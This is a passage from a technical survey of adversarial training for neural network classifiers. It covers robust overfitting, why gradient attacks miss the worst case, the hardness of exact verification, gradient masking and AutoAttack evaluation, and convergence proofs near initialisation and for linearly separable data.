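If the ordinary loss is smooth in the weights, the robust loss is weakly convex, so a large enough p makes the objective in step 1 *strongly convex*, meaning that it curves upwards at no less than a fixed rate and therefore has a single minimiser. For a convex R, replacing one training example moves that minimiser by at most 2M/(pn), whether or not R has kinks. Step 2 is approximately a gradient step on the function E from the previous section's convergence proof, with p in place of 2L. E is smooth even where R has kinks, so the argument for smooth losses applies again. For weakly convex losses, the bound is proportional to T^q/n, as in ordinary training, if step 1 gets within a distance of order 1/n of the minimiser.

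In experiments on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, robust test accuracy no longer fell late in training. The next table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that a large network classified correctly under AutoAttack. TRADES is a variant of the robust loss that penalises changes in the network's output under attack.

| Training method | Robust loss | TRADES loss |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 50.8 | 51.9 |
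| ME-A | 51.7 | 55.2 |
| SGD with extra data | 58.4 | 59.5 |
| ME-A with extra data | 59.1 | 62.8 |

ME-A gained about 3 points with TRADES but less than 1 point with the standard robust loss, compared with 7.6 points from extra data with that loss. The 2024 paper also reports that weight averaging, which tests the network using a running average of its weights from training, is about as accurate as ME-A. Weight averaging is the limiting case of ME-A as p goes to zero, where the stability guarantee disappears. The gain therefore does not seem to depend on the property that the theorem requires, and may come from the averaging in step 2.

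### Do the kinks cause robust overfitting?

Xiao and colleagues offered their 2022 bound as a possible explanation. More steps reduce the training loss but increase McαT, so beyond some point the sum of the two bounds rises. This happens sooner for larger budgets. In their experiments with a constant learning rate, robust test accuracy fell faster when the budget was larger.

But a growing upper bound does not imply that the gap grows. Proving that would require a lower bound on the gap, and the available lower bounds apply only to the distance between the two runs' weights. Bassily and colleagues constructed a loss, essentially a maximum of linear functions, on which this distance is proportional to α√T. Xiao and colleagues adapted it in 2022 to get a distance proportional to cα√T, the same rate as the tightened upper bound above. However, weights can be far apart without any difference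 in test loss, and the adapted function is not shown to be the robust loss of any model. The result therefore does not support the paper's claim that robust test accuracy must fall at least as fast as ε√T.

Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025), in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, proved a lower bound on the test loss itself. With a step size proportional to 1/√n, one pass through the data brings the test loss within about 1/√n of its minimum, but after a second pass the excess can be a constant, however large n is. For a smooth convex loss, the bound of Hardt and colleagues on the generalisation gap would still be of order 1/√n after two passes. Kinks can therefore cause actual overfitting. However, the proof uses a loss designed to lead SGD to a bad solution, with about 512 weights per training example, and this loss does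 not come from adversarial training. The paper also shows that SGD can be unstable without overfitting, because it generalises well during the first pass even when its stability bound is already useless.

The timing of robust overfitting also fits the 2022 bound poorly. When the learning rate varies, the bound uses the sum of the learning rates over all steps in place of αT. In one set of experiments, Xiao and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.1 for 100 passes, 0.01 for the next 50 and 0.001 for the last 50. The last 100 passes therefore increase the sum, and with it the bound on the gap, by only 5.5%. Yet robust test accuracy began to fall at around the 100th pass.

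The term McαT does not depend on n, so it gives no reason to expect that more data would stop the late rise in robust error. Yet Rice and colleagues saw no severe overfitting once they added the 500,000 images. ReLU networks also have kinks in ordinary training, but they rarely overfit in this way there.

Tian and Mao (2025), in *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*, blame the sign function in PGD, which can make the attack jump when the weights barely change. They replaced sign(z) with the smooth function tanh(γz), which approaches sign(z) as γ grows. With γ = 100,000, the test error under the training attack rose after the 100th pass as usual, but with γ = 10 it did not. This suggests that jumps in the attack matter, but a weaker attack could also explain the result, since networks trained with a small γ were still vulnerable to ordinary PGD, even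 on their training images. Their theory does not settle which explanation is right. For attacks that vary smoothly with the weights, their general bound shrinks as the training set grows, but it at least doubles with every training step, which makes it uninformative for any realistic run. They acknowledge that upper bounds may be inadequate to explain poor generalisation.

Other explanations for the late decline in robustness focus on the data or the training loss. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) compares networks at their most robust point with the same networks at the end of training. Many test images that had lost their robustness were still classified correctly without an attack. The paper attributes this to memorised noise that an attacker can exploit. Robey and colleagues attribute the decline to the attacker's surrogate loss. Their margin-based attack largely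 avoided it, even though that attack can also switch abruptly between perturbations.

Memorisation is compatible with the stability analysis, since a network that memorises an example depends heavily on it. The disagreement is over whether kinks cause this dependence. The extra-data result favours memorisation of a limited training set as the explanation, while the success of ME-A and weight averaging fits either explanation.

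## Non-concavity in the input: why an attack can miss the worst case

Danskin's theorem and the convergence proof for losses with kinks both assume the attacker finds the worst perturbation. A network's loss is generally not concave in its input, so an attack that uses gradient ascent can stop at a local maximum well below the highest one.

### Two hidden units are enough

A ReLU bends upwards at its kink, which a concave function never does. Each unit adds an upward bend to the network's score if its output weight is positive and a downward bend if it is negative. Most networks have both kinds of unit, so the score is neither convex nor concave in the input. Smooth units round off these bends but do not remove them.

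Take a network with one input and two hidden units, and let its output be the loss at perturbation δ:

ℓ(δ) = 2·max(0, −δ − 0.2) + max(0, δ − 0.2), with δ between −1 and 1.

The loss is zero between −0.2 and 0.2 and rises on both sides, twice as steeply on the left. The result of gradient ascent depends on where it starts.

| Starting point | Slope there | End point | Loss at the end point |
|---|---|---|---|
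| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| −0.5 | −2 | −1 | 1.6 |

The true maximum is 1.6, at δ = −1. An attack started at 0 does not move, and one started at 0.5 stops at half the maximum. Random restarts easily solve the problem with one input. A uniformly random start leads to the true maximum 40% of the time, so the probability that ten starts all miss it is 0.6%.

### Training and testing with a lower bound

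The robust loss is the maximum loss over all allowed perturbations, so the loss that an attack reaches is a lower bound on it. Training can reduce this lower bound without reducing the robust loss. In the two-unit example, suppose the output weights start at a = 2 and b = 1. If the attack always starts at 0.5, it ends at δ = 1, where the loss is 0.8b and does not depend on a. Training therefore shrinks b. Once b reaches zero, the loss on the attacked input has fallen from 0.8 to 0, but the robust loss is still 1.6. If the attack starts at 0 instead, both units are inactive, so the gradient with respect to the weights is zero and training changes nothing.

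An inexact attack also removes the upper bound on the robust error that cross-entropy provides. PGD finds only a lower bound on the exact maximum cross-entropy, so dividing its value by log 2 does not bound the robust error in either direction.

In testing, a weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is. Mądry and colleagues measured the reported 89.3% accuracy of their MNIST network using PGD with 100 steps and 20 random starts. With 40 steps and one start, they measured 93.2% for the same network. Raising only the number of steps to 100 gave 91.8%, and raising only the number of starts to 20 gave 90.4%. An attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and a later section covers certified upper bounds.

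### The exact worst case is hard to compute

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that deciding whether a ReLU network has any input that meets given linear constraints on its inputs and outputs is an NP-complete problem. An algorithm that solved every instance in time polynomial in the network's size would also give fast algorithms for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. An appendix to *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) extends the result to the inner problem of robust training.

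The proof encodes a logic puzzle called 3-SAT as a network. The puzzle has n clauses, each requiring at least one of three statements to be true. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are 1 for true and 0 for false, then 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) is 1 if the clause holds and 0 otherwise. The sum over all clauses reaches n only if every clause holds, so anyone who could always find the highest output could solve every such puzzle. The proof must also exclude fractional inputs, because three values of ⅓ would satisfy a clause. The paper's check wrongly accepts an input of ½, but requiring |x − ½| to be close to ½ fixes this.

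Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, describes a simpler reduction that needs no such check:

1. Take a set of points, some of them joined by edges. Give each point i an input xᵢ between 0 and 1.
2. For each edge, use two hidden units to compute |xᵢ − xⱼ| = max(0, xᵢ − xⱼ) + max(0, xⱼ − xᵢ). The network's output is the sum over all edges.
3. With the other inputs fixed, the output is convex in xᵢ, so moving xᵢ to either 0 or 1 can be done without lowering it. Repeating this for every input leads to a corner of the box, where every input is 0 or 1.
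4. At a corner, an edge adds 1 if its two ends differ and 0 if they match. The highest output is therefore the largest number of edges that any division of the points into two groups can cut.

Finding that number is the Max-Cut problem, which is NP-hard. The inputs whose coordinates all lie between 0 and 1 are exactly those within an ℓ∞ budget of ½ around the point where every coordinate is ½.

The same network also has poor local maxima. If four points form a square, the alternating inputs (0, 1, 0, 1) cut all four edges and give an output of 4. At (0, 0, 1, 1) the output is only 2, but no small allowed change raises it, so a gradient attack that reaches this point stops there.

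*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that even approximating a ReLU network's maximum within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard, because the approximation would reveal whether the maximum is zero or positive, which is already hard to determine. The paper also shows that, under a standard assumption, no method is in general much faster than going through every region of the input space on which the network is linear. A network with d inputs and one hidden layer of n units can have about nᵈ such regions.

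*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves a related result about the smallest ℓ1 perturbation that changes a network's answer. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate of its size within a factor of about ln n for a network with n units. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves hardness even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

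Soltanalian shows that networks can remain hard to verify after one kind of random noise is added to their weights. The proof uses a 3-SAT construction in which solvable and unsolvable puzzles give clearly different maximum outputs. Both this difference and the total effect of the noise grow in proportion to the number of clauses, so a small fixed noise level cannot hide the difference. Under a standard assumption, therefore, no exact verifier runs in polynomial expected time on the noisy versions of all networks.

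All these theorems concern the hardest networks of a given size. As Soltanalian points out, they do not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify, so we need experiments to find out how much PGD misses on a trained network.

### Exact answers on small networks

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) compares PGD with the exact worst case. Its method gives each ReLU an on/off variable. Fixing all these variables makes the network linear and the worst case easy to find, so a solver searches the combinations and discards those that cannot produce it. The table shows the robust error on MNIST for one small convolutional design, trained by minimising an upper bound on the robust loss. Budgets are on a scale from 0 to 1.

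| Budget | Error found by PGD (%) | Exact robust error (%) | Share of vulnerable images that PGD missed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.11 | 4.38 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 9.54 | 10.68 | 11 |
| 0.3 | 22.70 | 25.79 | 12 |
| 0.4 | 39.22 | 48.98 | 20 |

PGD's estimate of the error was nearly exact at the smallest budget but almost 10 percentage points too low at the largest. PGD was most likely to miss images whose smallest successful perturbation was close to the budget.

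These networks were unusually easy to verify. At a budget of 0.1, the allowed perturbations could switch only about 121 of the network's 4,804 ReLUs on or off, and the solver needed 3.5 seconds per image. When the same design was trained with PGD, the perturbations could switch 546 ReLUs, and the average time rose to 136 seconds. The solver ran out of time on some images, so it could only place the robust error between 4.21% and 7.21%, compared with the PGD attack's estimate of 4.10%. For a smaller PGD-trained network with 400 ReLUs, the solver found the exact robust error, which was 9.74%, compared with the attack's estimate of 9.03%. Exact measurements are therefore hardest to get for adversarially trained networks, and the large gap at a budget of 0.4 may not carry over to them.

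### What 100,000 random starts can show

Mądry and colleagues also used their 100,000 PGD runs per image, described earlier, to judge PGD. For each of five test images, the final losses were close together with no outliers, for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients with respect to the input would find much higher losses than PGD. They compared this to cryptography, where a system need only resist attackers with limited computing power.

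The experiment is good evidence that a single run of PGD does about as well as many runs on these images. Any better maximum is probably very hard for PGD to reach, because if even 0.003% of random starts led to one, 100,000 starts would have a 95% chance of finding it. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated, much higher maxima could still exist.

Losses from different runs can be close together without being near the maximum, however. Suppose a network has 784 inputs, one for each pixel of an MNIST image, and its loss is the average of 784 copies of the two-unit example, one per input. The highest loss is still 1.6. From a random start, each copy ends at 1.6 with probability 40%, at 0.8 with probability 40% and at its starting value of 0 with probability 20%. The network's final loss therefore has a mean of 0.96, which is 60% of the maximum, and a standard deviation of only 0.02.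 More than 99% of runs end between 0.90 and 1.02, and the probability that a run reaches 1.6 is about 10⁻³¹². Yet an attacker who tried both ends of each input's allowed range would find the maximum immediately.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Gradient-based Attacks with Symbolic Intervals*, found a similar failure in trained networks. Their attack computes bounds on the network's output over a small region around the current input, moves in the direction that raises those bounds, and then runs PGD from there. They chose two MNIST images on which PGD had failed but their attack had succeeded, and repeated the restart experiment on them. PGD found no misclassification from 100,000 starts, and its losses were again closely concentrated. The new attack succeeded from more than 50,000 of its 100,000 starts.

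Tests on 1,024 random images give a better estimate of how often PGD fails than two images chosen because it fails on them. On two fully connected networks trained with PGD, the new attack raised the success rate from 39.2% to 56.2% and from 34.4% to 44.4% in the same attack time. On the convolutional network that Mądry and colleagues released as a public challenge, it raised the rate from 7.2% to 11.6%.

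These results show that PGD's losses can be concentrated well below the maximum. They do not strictly refute the conjecture, because the bounds use information about the network beyond its input gradients. The better attack was too slow for practical training. On a small network, Wang and colleagues needed about 15.5 hours to reach 80% robust accuracy with it, 47 times as long as with PGD.

### A proof that gradient ascent reaches a local maximum

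Gradient ascent isn't guaranteed to reach even a local maximum, because it could stall on a flat stretch or at a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but some directions still lead upwards. Deng, He and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, ruled this out for one kind of network. The network has d inputs and one hidden layer of m units that compute log(1 + exp(z)), a smooth version of the ReLU. The loss is the squared error (y − f)², where f is the network's output, and the attack has an ℓ2 budget.

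The theorem assumes that the weights are random, as they are before training, and that the error y − f stays away from zero throughout the budget. The width m must be at least of order d^(5/2), and the budget at most of order 1/(log m)². The proof then has three parts, each of which holds with high probability:

1. Inside the ball of allowed perturbations, the gradient does not vanish. Each step of size η raises the loss by an amount of order η, so the attack soon reaches the surface.
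2. On the surface there are no saddle points at which the attack could stall.
3. After a number of steps of order 1/η², the attack is therefore within a distance of order √η of a local maximum. If the step size then shrinks at a suitable rate, it converges to that maximum.

Deng and colleagues also showed that the local maxima become more concentrated when inputs and budgets are scaled down together, which may partly explain why Mądry and colleagues saw similar losses.

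The theorem covers only networks that have not yet been trained, and it does not guarantee that the local maximum is close to the global one. The required width is also large. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, d^(5/2) is about 17 million, and this must be multiplied by an unspecified constant. Mianjy and Arora's guarantee for PGD, which the next section covers, applies during training but requires the attacker to use a different loss.

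### When the gradient misleads

A defence can make these search problems worse without making the network more robust, which researchers call gradient masking. Suppose an engineer multiplies all of a trained network's scores by 1,000. This changes no predictions, so the robust error stays the same. But if there are two labels and the correct one led by 0.2, it now leads by 200, and the other label's probability is about 10⁻⁸⁷. The gradient of the cross-entropy is proportional to that probability, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so PGD does not move and the network looks robust.

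According to *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025), Athalye and colleagues identified three forms of the problem, along with ways round them:

- *Shattered gradients* come from operations such as rounding, which have no useful derivative. The attacker can replace the operation with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.
- *Stochastic gradients* come from defences that randomly alter the input. The attacker can average the gradient over many random draws.
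- *Vanishing or exploding gradients* are too small or too large to use. The attacker can sometimes rewrite the problem in different variables to avoid them.

Gradient masking can also arise by accident. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) reports it in some runs of TRADES but not in others with identical settings. The evidence was that a gradient-free attack succeeded more often than PGD, which should not happen when the gradients are informative. Small batches and high learning rates made the problem more common.

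Another check is to give the attacker an unlimited budget. The attacker can then replace the whole image, so accuracy should fall to zero. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which studies classifiers for marks on ballot papers, one network still had 16% accuracy under an iterative attack with this budget, which can only be because the attack failed.

### How reliable evaluation is now

One response to misleading gradients was to test every defence with the same varied set of attacks. AutoAttack, as *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes it, has fixed settings and combines four attacks:

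- APGD on the cross-entropy.
- APGD aimed at particular wrong labels, with a loss that is a ratio of score differences. Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves this ratio unchanged.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer.
- Square Attack, which changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help, without using gradients.

AutoAttack combines four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that when Croce and Hein, who designed AutoAttack, used it to test more than 50 defended networks, they found lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points.

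For standard adversarially trained image classifiers, attacks stronger than AutoAttack now lower the measured accuracy only slightly. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, tested the ten highest-ranked CIFAR-10 networks on a public leaderboard. A 100-step PGD attack on the cross-entropy gave accuracies 2.2 to 6.9 points higher than AutoAttack did. A combination of 17 attacks gave accuracies 0.07 to 0.99 points lower than AutoAttack, and the gap was less than 0.2 points for nine of the ten networks. The choice of loss explains part of PGD's weakness. An attack that maximised the difference between the highest wrong-class probability and the correct-class probability came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack on every network, in about 3% of AutoAttack's running time.

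This agreement makes large errors in the leaderboard figures less likely, but most of the 17 attacks are variants of PGD and could miss the same adversarial examples. Nobody has computed the exact robust error of these large networks, so the gap between it and the leaderboard figures is unknown.

Newer training methods should still be evaluated with the stronger tests. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a network trained with a one-step attack was 51.31% accurate under a 50-step PGD attack but 42.43% under AutoAttack, a difference large enough to change how methods rank.

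Evaluation is less settled for defences that alter the input before classifying it, because a fixed set of attacks may not suit them. Public leaderboards excluded defences with random or non-differentiable parts for this reason, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025). Researchers test such defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence. *Keep It Real* (2025) did this for defences that compress and reconstruct each image. The accuracy of one defence collapsed, while that of another, whose reconstructions looked more realistic, fell only a little. The second result is less conclusive, because another attack might still succeed.

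Researchers also disagree about how well attacks are tested. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) argues that comparisons between attacks often have methodological flaws, and proposes a standard benchmark. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, write that many evaluations of defences still lack rigour and that robustness to small perturbations remains largely unsolved. They expect language models to be harder to evaluate than image classifiers, partly because text is discrete, which makes gradient-based search less effective.

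## Non-convexity in the weights and the proofs that work around it

Even with an exact attack, the loss would still be non-convex in the weights, so training could settle at stationary weights that are far from the best. The maximum over perturbations does not cause this non-convexity, because a maximum of convex functions is convex. Linear classifiers therefore still have a convex training problem under attack.

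The non-convexity comes from the network. Consider the network max(0, ax) + max(0, bx) with trainable weights a and b, and two training inputs, 1 and −1, both labelled +1. The weight settings (1, −1) and (−1, 1) differ only in the order of the hidden units, so both compute the same function, |x|, and have a logistic loss of 0.313. At their midpoint, (0, 0), the output is always zero and the loss is 0.693, whereas a convex loss would be at most 0.313 there. An attacker who can shift each input by up to 0.3 raises the loss at the two original settings to 0.403 and leaves it at 0.693 at the midpoint, so the robust loss is non-convex for the same reason as the ordinary one.

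### Which remedies carry over from ordinary training

Theorists have ways to prove that ordinary training reaches a global minimum despite non-convexity. One of them applies to very wide networks. Let F = ½ Σᵢ (fᵢ − yᵢ)² be the squared error on n examples, where fᵢ is the network's output on example i, and let J be the matrix whose i-th row is the gradient of fᵢ with respect to the weights. The gradient of F is Jᵀ(f − y). If the smallest singular value σ of J is positive, which requires the n rows to be linearly independent, then

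‖∇F‖² ≥ σ²‖f − y‖² = 2σ²F.

The gradient can then be zero only where F = 0, so every stationary point is a global minimum. If F is also smooth with constant L, a gradient step of size 1/L lowers F by at least (σ²/L)F, by the descent lemma, so the loss shrinks by at least a fixed factor at each step. In a wide enough network the weights barely move during training, so J barely changes and σ stays positive.

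*Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019) explains why this argument fails when the inputs are attacked. The matrix J need not have full rank for the robust loss, and the attack can change abruptly when the weights change slightly, so the loss on the attacked inputs may not even be continuous. A network that fits the current attacked inputs may also do badly on those the attack produces next.

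A different property of wide networks does carry over. Close to the starting weights θ₀, the output is almost linear in the weights:

f(θ, x) ≈ f(θ₀, x) + ∇f(θ₀, x)·(θ − θ₀).

This is the near-initialisation regime, also called the lazy or neural tangent kernel regime. The output is still non-linear in the input x, so finding the worst perturbation is as hard as before. But a convex loss of this approximate output is convex in the weights, and it stays convex after taking the maximum over perturbations.

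### Proofs near the starting weights

The main theorem of Gao and colleagues covers deep ReLU networks and any attack that respects the budget. After each gradient step, training projects the weights back to within a distance r/√m of their starting values in every layer, where m is the width. Let θ* be the weights with the lowest robust loss in this region. The proof combines near-linearity with the theory of online learning, which studies learners who face a new loss function at every step:

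1. Hold the attacked inputs of step t fixed. Because the loss is almost convex in the weights, the loss at θₜ exceeds the loss at θ* by at most gₜ·(θₜ − θ*) plus a small error, where gₜ is the gradient used in the update.
2. Each update changes the squared distance to θ* by at most −2αgₜ·(θₜ − θ*) + α²‖gₜ‖², where α is the step size. The squared distance cannot fall below zero, so the average of gₜ·(θₜ − θ*) becomes small over a long run with a small α.
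3. The loss of θ* on the attacked inputs never exceeds its robust loss. At some step, the training loss on attacked inputs is therefore at most the robust loss of θ* plus a small target error τ.

The proof never compares the attacks at two different steps, so it still holds if they change abruptly from one step to the next. It needs on the order of r²H²/τ² steps, where H is the number of trained layers, and a width of at least the order of both r⁹H¹⁶/τ⁷ and d², where d is the input dimension. If the unspecified constants were 1, setting r = 1, H = 2 and τ = 0.1 would require about 650 billion units per layer.

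The theorem bounds the loss under the attack used in training, which can be far below the robust loss. It holds even if the attack leaves every input unchanged. It is also consistent with the FGSM-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which resisted FGSM but not PGD. Bounding the robust loss itself requires the additional assumption that the attack is exact.

The theorem above requires neither smooth hidden units nor a width exponential in the input dimension, although later papers often describe this work as requiring both. A version for networks with one hidden layer does assume smooth units, and it omits the projection step. The exponential width arises in a separate question, whether the region near the starting weights contains a robust network. Gao and colleagues assume that the functions available in the infinite-width limit include one that fits every allowed perturbation of every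 training input. A finite network can then approximate this function, but the distance r that its weights must travel generally grows exponentially with d, and so does the required width.

They also prove that robust fitting needs more capacity, as measured by VC dimension. The VC dimension of a class of classifiers is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Any class that can robustly fit every labelling of n well-separated inputs, each with d values, has a VC dimension of at least order nd. Without an attacker, a suitable network architecture needs only order n log n. For 50,000 images with 3,072 colour values each, as in CIFAR-10, the two bounds are about 150 million and 540,000, up to constant factors.

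In *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020) removed the exponential dependence on dimension for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They assume that the training inputs are well separated, and show that a robust network then exists near the starting weights. Their proof requires the network to be nearly linear in its weights at every possible input, not just at the training inputs, because the attacker chooses inputs after seeing the weights. The guarantee again covers only the attack used in training.

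Their width is polynomial in d and in (n/τ)^(1/s), where s measures the separation between examples, so it grows rapidly as examples get closer together. With n = 50,000 and τ = 0.1, (n/τ)^(1/s) is 2.5 × 10¹¹ at s = 0.5 and about 10⁵⁷ at s = 0.1.

The results above concern the training data, whereas Li and Telgarsky bound the robust loss on unseen data, for two-class ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They allow noisy labels, overlapping classes and perturbations of constant size, but assume that the attack finds the worst perturbation at every training step. Their proof compares the trained network with an arbitrary reference network whose weights are close to the initial weights. It does not require a training loss near zero, because even the best robust loss may be high when labels are noisy. Training stops once the weights have moved twice a preset distance, which must be at least the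 distance from the initial weights to those of the reference network. This limits how complex the trained network can become, and therefore the gap between its training and test loss.

By the last corollary, if training takes n steps on n examples and the width is √n, the robust test loss approaches the lowest value that any measurable function can achieve as n grows. With 50,000 examples, this width is only about 224 hidden units. The proof requires the width to grow more slowly than n because the bound on the gap contains a term proportional to √(width/n), which disappears when there is no attacker. Li and Telgarsky do not know whether this limit on width is necessary, and they note that Mądry and colleagues found wider networks more robust in practice.

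This generality comes with a slow guaranteed rate. If the preset distance is r/ρ, where ρ is a scaling factor on the output that shrinks with the target error τ, the theorem requires a width of order r⁸/τ⁸ and a number of examples of order r¹⁰/τ¹⁰. Cutting τ tenfold multiplies the required number of examples by ten billion, even if r stays the same. Li and Telgarsky leave open whether a similar theorem holds when training uses PGD instead of an exact attack.

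### Are networks near the starting weights robust at all?

The main objection to these proofs is that the networks they cover may all be vulnerable. Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, study networks of the form (1/√m) Σⱼ aⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x), with random signs aⱼ and inputs of length 1. The starting weights are standard normal, and each hidden unit's weights stay within C₀/√m of their starting values, for some constant C₀. For any given input, with high probability over the starting weights, a single gradient step on the input changes the prediction of every network in this region. The step's length is of order 1/√d, where d is the input dimension. For CIFAR-10, 1/√d is about 2% of the input's length.

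The reason is that training in this region can change the output by only a constant:

1. At the start, the output is a sum of m terms with random signs, divided by √m, so its size is around 1.
2. Moving one hidden unit's weights by C₀/√m changes that unit's term by at most C₀/√m. Adding up m such changes and dividing by √m gives a total change of at most C₀.
3. The gradient of the output with respect to the input has d coordinates of size around 1, so its length is of order √d. Training barely alters this length. A perturbation of length k/√d against the gradient therefore changes the output by about k, and a large enough constant k flips its sign.

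So at a budget of order 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors, every network in the region has a robust error of at least 90% for any data distribution on the unit sphere. This holds even when every label is +1, where a classifier that always outputs +1 would have no robust error. The theorem also covers adversarial training, because it applies to all weights in the region, however the learner found them.

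The width m must be at least of order d^2.4 and at most of order exp(d^0.24). If the constants in these limits were 1, no width would satisfy both until d reached about 3 million, far above the 3,072 inputs of CIFAR-10. The evidence for realistic sizes is therefore experimental. Wang, Mianjy and colleagues found that robust accuracy dropped sharply at budgets around 1/√d and rose when they let the weights move further from their starting values.

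They suggest that Gao and colleagues may be wrong to assume that a robust network exists nearby, but the two results can both be true. C₀ does not depend on d, whereas the distance r in the existence result may grow exponentially with d, in which case the width exceeds the upper limit of exp(d^0.24). Li and Telgarsky likewise let the weights move a distance that depends on the data and grows as the target error shrinks. Their objection does show that robust networks cannot stay within a fixed distance of the starting weights as d grows, at least for moderate widths. A proof for practical networks therefore has to follow the weights beyond a fixed distance.

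### A proof for any width, on linearly separable data

Mianjy and Arora (2023) give such a proof in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, analysing both the PGD attack and the weight updates. Their network has one hidden layer of any width m, with leaky ReLU units that compute max(qz, z) for a slope q between 0 and 1. The output weights are fixed at ±κ, and the simplest choice is κ = 1/√m. The task is binary classification, and the attack has an ℓ2 budget ε (ν in the paper).

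**The reflected loss.** The learner minimises the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−z)), where z is the margin, while the attacker maximises the reflected loss −log(1 + exp(z)). Both losses rise as the margin falls, so with two classes the same perturbation is worst under both. The reflected loss is concave in the margin and is a lower bound on the 0-1 loss, which fits the earlier argument for separate losses.

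The reflected loss also gives the attacker better gradients. At a margin of 10, the slope of the logistic loss is −0.00005, so a gradient attack hardly changes the input, but the slope of the reflected loss is −0.99995. An attack that uses only the sign of the gradient, such as FGSM, is the same with either loss.

**The PGD guarantee.** Call a perturbation β-effective if it lowers the margin, divided by the length of the vector of all hidden weights, to −β or below. With κ = 1/√m, the theorem requires β to be at least 2ε(1 − q). It measures success by 1/(1 + exp(z)), a soft count of errors that lies between 0 and 1 and is above ½ exactly when the prediction is wrong. If a β-effective perturbation exists, PGD finds one whose soft error is at least half as large, minus a term that shrinks like one over the number of attack steps. The proof goes as follows:

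1. Let δ* be the effective perturbation and δₜ the current one. Around δₜ the network is linear in its input, and this linear function can be extended to δ*.
2. The extension misjudges the output at δ* only through hidden units that switch between the two points. The condition on β keeps this error small enough that the extension still rates δ* as wrong, by at least half the true amount.
3. The reflected loss is concave in the margin, so a small gradient step moves δₜ closer to δ* unless the current attack is already good enough.
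4. The distance starts at no more than ε and cannot keep falling, so PGD soon reaches a good enough attack.

**The end-to-end rate.** Assume that a linear classifier with a weight vector v of length 1 separates the data with margin γ, so that y v·x ≥ γ for every example. If the budget ε is smaller than γ, each attacked input still has a margin of at least γ − ε under v. The proof tracks the inner product of the hidden weights with a fixed target in which every unit's weights point along v or −v, according to the sign of its output weight:

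1. Each update raises this inner product by at least αq(γ − ε) times the soft error on the attacked example, where α is the step size.
2. The squared length of the weights grows by at most 3α per step, so after T steps the length is at most its starting value plus √(3αT).
3. The inner product cannot exceed the length of the weights. If the expected soft error stayed above τ, the inner product would grow in proportion to T and eventually overtake a length that grows only like √T. The expected soft error must therefore fall to τ within a number of steps of order 1/(q²(γ − ε)²τ²).

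This argument, which comes from the classical analysis of the perceptron, requires only that every update makes progress in one fixed direction, so it works without convexity and without weights near their starting values. The slope q must be positive for every hidden unit to contribute to that progress, which rules out ordinary ReLUs.

Each step uses a fresh example, so the bound on steps also bounds the number of examples needed. In the linear case, q = 1, with inputs of length at most 1, the bound is 128(1 + ε)²/((γ − ε)²τ²) steps, which guarantees a robust error of at most 2τ. For a robust error of 10% with γ = 0.1, the bound is about 23 million steps when ε = 0.05 and about 610 million when ε = 0.09. Including the attack steps, the total computation is at most of order 1/((γ − ε)⁴τ⁵).

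If the data are linearly separable with a margin above ε, a linear classifier could already be perfectly robust, as Mianjy and Arora acknowledge. They argue that nobody had proved even this case for adversarially trained networks without restricting the width or starting weights.

The theorem for PGD also bounds only the share of inputs for which a β-effective perturbation exists, which is a serious restriction. With κ = 1/√m, a perturbation of length ε changes the normalised margin by at most ε. If q is ½ or less, β must be at least ε, so no perturbation can lower the normalised margin of a correctly classified input to −β. The bound then covers only inputs that the network misclassifies without any attack. Mianjy and Arora show that shrinking the output weights can make β as small as desired, but this shrinks the effect of every perturbation by the same factor.

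The perceptron argument holds for any attack within the budget, so with an exact attack it bounds the robust error by 2τ for every positive q. The result is therefore meaningful for strongly non-linear units if the attack is exact, but the PGD analysis does not remove the need for that assumption. The guarantee with PGD is strongest for linear classifiers, where β can be zero.

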